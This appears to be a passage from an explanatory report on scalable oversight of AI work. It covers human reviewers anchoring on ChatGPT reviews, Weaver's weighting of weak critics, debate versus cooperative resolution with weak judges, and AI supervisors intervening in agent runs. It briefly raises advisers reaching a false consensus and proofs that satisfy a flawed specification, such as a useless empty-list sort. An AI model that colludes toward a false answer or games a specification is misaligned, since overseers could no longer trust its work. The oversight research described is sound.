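The human detection rate of 50% results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how good the reviewers were. The test also didn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them described the known bug. On code from two large company repositories, where finding bugs more often requires knowledge of the project, detection fell by up to 25.5%.

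### Developers who start from an AI review

Adding up separate reviews like this also assumes that people would find the same bugs after reading the AI's comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of reading such comments first. They asked 29 professional developers to review small Java or Python programs with planted issues, such as duplicated code or a conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4. In a third condition, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review but told the developers it was automatic. Each condition had 24 reviews.

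| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that drew comments, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review (mean, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

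ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers given these reviews had searched as well as those who started from scratch, and had missed issues independently of ChatGPT, they would have found about 71%. They found no more than people working alone. Some issues may have been hard for both ChatGPT and the developers, but the developers also concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. The extra issues in their reports were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the severity of ChatGPT's additional issues at 1.6 out of 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones.

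The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. Still, the AI review showed no sign of saving time, even when every comment in it was correct, because people had to read and check the comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which reviewers who saw AI-suggested fixes took more than 5% longer.

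On average, the developers kept 7.1 of ChatGPT's 8.8 comments. Tufano's team did not count how many of these were mistaken, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the developers filtered out false alarms as well as OpenAI's contractors did. A current model would find more of the planted issues than GPT-4 did, which would improve the developers' final reports. But if people look mainly where the AI has looked, they will add little when it misses something.

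Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished. The two checks would then be independent, as hospital double-checks of drugs are meant to be. They did not test this, but people and AI seem to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human and ChatGPT comments on 179 code changes and found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions. About 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

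### How Weaver combines weak critics

Several AI critics can also check the same work. In *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), four AI reviewers together passed 41.5% of the tests, while one of them, Codex, passed 20.1% alone. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much money, while an instruction to explore the code more thoroughly improved it by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more.

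Critics also disagree, and a simple vote gives a poor critic as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a method that uses very few questions with known answers to estimate how much to trust each critic. In the main experiment, a model answered every question 100 times, 33 critics scored each answer, and Weaver chose the answer it rated most likely to be right.

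Weaver first converts all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. It then turns each score into an approval or a rejection, using a cut-off based on a few questions with known answers. Next, it drops critics that approve or reject nearly everything when the true share of right answers is far less extreme.

It estimates the accuracy of the remaining critics from how often they agree. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that a critic approves, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it approves. If two critics' mistakes are independent, then

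share approved by both = *p* × *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *b*₁ × *b*₂

It follows that the share approved by both exceeds what chance would produce by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*a*₁ − *b*₁) × (*a*₂ − *b*₂)

A critic that approves answers at random has equal *a* and *b*, so it agrees with the others no more often than chance. Two good critics agree much more often, because both respond to whether the answer is right. With at least three critics, there are enough pairs to work out *a* and *b* for each one. This works only if most critics are better than guessing, because critics that are consistently wrong also agree with one another.

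Finally, Weaver combines the votes. If a critic approves a fraction *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *a*/*b*, and its rejection multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). Suppose a good critic approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while two poor critics each approve 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the good critic rejects an answer and the poor ones approve it, the answer wins a majority vote. But if the answer started with an even chance of being right, its odds are now 1/7 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 0.21, which is a 17% chance.

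The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B to answer four collections of questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects.

| Way of choosing an answer | Right on average |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Average the scores of ten highly ranked critics | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Choose a right answer whenever there is one | 91.9% |

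Weighting explains only part of the 18.6-point advantage over plain averaging, because the two methods used different sets of critics. When both used the same critics, Weaver's advantage was 2.4 to 10.1 points. Dropping uninformative critics also helped, raising Weaver's average from 79.4% to 85.2% in a separate comparison.

Weaver's weak point is its assumption that critics make independent mistakes. Two copies of the same critic always agree, so Weaver would rate both as highly accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional critic helped less, partly because the critics had similar biases on hard questions. Weaver also can succeed only if at least one of the answers it chooses from is right. An expert usually submits a single piece of work for review, and Weaver's success at picking the best of 100 answers doesn't show how often it would approve a single wrong one.

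### Letting stronger models settle their disagreement

A weak critic can also use arguments from stronger models. In a debate, two strong models defend different answers and a weaker one judges which is right. Supporters of debate argue that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a cooperative method on 620 difficult questions. Two strong models had given different answers to each question, and exactly one answer was right.

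In the debates, each strong model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In the cooperative version, the two models looked for the specific claim their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which got about 20% of the questions right without help.

The judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time after a debate, 62.1% after cooperation, and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models. Debate did no better than guessing between the two proposed answers, which would give 50%.

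With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn from the arguments in a debate, while weak ones find it easier to verify an agreed answer.

But the weak judges hardly verified anything. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, including almost all the cases where it was wrong. Always trusting the better adviser would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than cooperation, although a real user might not know which adviser was better.

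So the cooperative method works mainly because experts correct each other. This could help when a critic cannot understand the work, but only if the advisers honestly try to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume they do, and warn that advisers could also reach a false consensus.

### Supervising an agent at work

In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), AI supervisors watched agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before an agent did something irreversible, such as issuing a refund, the supervisor could replace that action with another. It could intervene only once per run and was not told whether the agent would fail.

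To score an intervention, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment just before it. They let the same agent continue five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own original action, then compared the success rates. This avoids giving the supervisor credit when the agent would have recovered anyway. They also subtracted 5 points per intervention for the interruption. Of the 87 runs, 62 had originally failed and 25 had succeeded.

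| Supervisor | Net score | Gain in success on failing runs | Interventions in failing runs | False alarms in succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | 45.5 points | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | 43.5 points | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | 35.5 points | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | 32.9 points | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
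| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | 30.6 points | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, performed so close to the best supervisor that the difference could easily be chance. DeepSeek and Gemini wrote far more reasoning before each decision than the other three supervisors. All five intervened in nearly every failing run, but often at the wrong moment or with an action that did not rescue the task.

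False alarms did little harm in this simulation, because agents usually completed the task anyway. But 71% of the runs in the test were heading for failure. If only 5% were, and DeepSeek intervened at the same rates, about 70% of its interventions would be false alarms.

The result is also weak evidence about whether a model can supervise a stronger agent. All 62 failing runs came from small models, 41 of them from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash itself. A model can apparently supervise agents of about its own ability, at least in one simulated business and when the agents make honest mistakes.

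The researchers also gave four of the supervisors the complete failing runs, told them that the agent had failed and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it watched live. In live runs it often made the agent read a document early on, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three supervisors showed no clear difference between live and completed runs. A developer who wants a live supervisor should test it live, since skill at explaining past failures may not carry over to live runs.

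### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Canale and Soulis could score supervisors exactly, because a program compared the final refunds, emails and stock levels with what the task required. Automatic checks can also do some of a critic's work. A critic that suspects some code fails on an unusual input can run the code on that input. If the result is right, the critic can drop the objection before raising it. If the code fails, the author can reproduce the failure without relying on the critic's judgement.

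AI reviewers seldom use this advantage. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Both models spent most of their steps reading and searching.

Tests check only the cases that somebody thought of. The holiday program from the security experiments paid employees who bought minus five days, but it would still pass a test that checked only whether five extra days cost the right amount. The expected result in a test can also be wrong, and then a correct program fails.

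A machine-checked proof covers every case in the statement it proves. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. The program can do this without understanding the idea behind the proof or being able to find it. It is also no more likely to accept an invalid proof when a stronger model wrote it, unlike the AI critics that missed more of the mistakes from better models. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean can't process every mathematical proof. Many questions about research or patient care also have no formal version.

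Someone still has to check that the statement being proved means what it should. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order, so the proof could be flawless even though the program is useless. The statement should also have required the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

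*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that reliably verifying that a coding agent's output matches the user's intent is now harder than producing it. A less expert reviewer may be able to help with this. An office manager who can't program may know at once that nobody should be able to buy a negative number of holiday days. A theorem's statement is also often much shorter than its proof. In advanced mathematics, though, a small change to a definition can make a hard theorem trivial, and it may take a specialist to notice. A model that misunderstood the request may also repeat the mistake in its tests or formal statement, so it is safer to have someone else write or check them.
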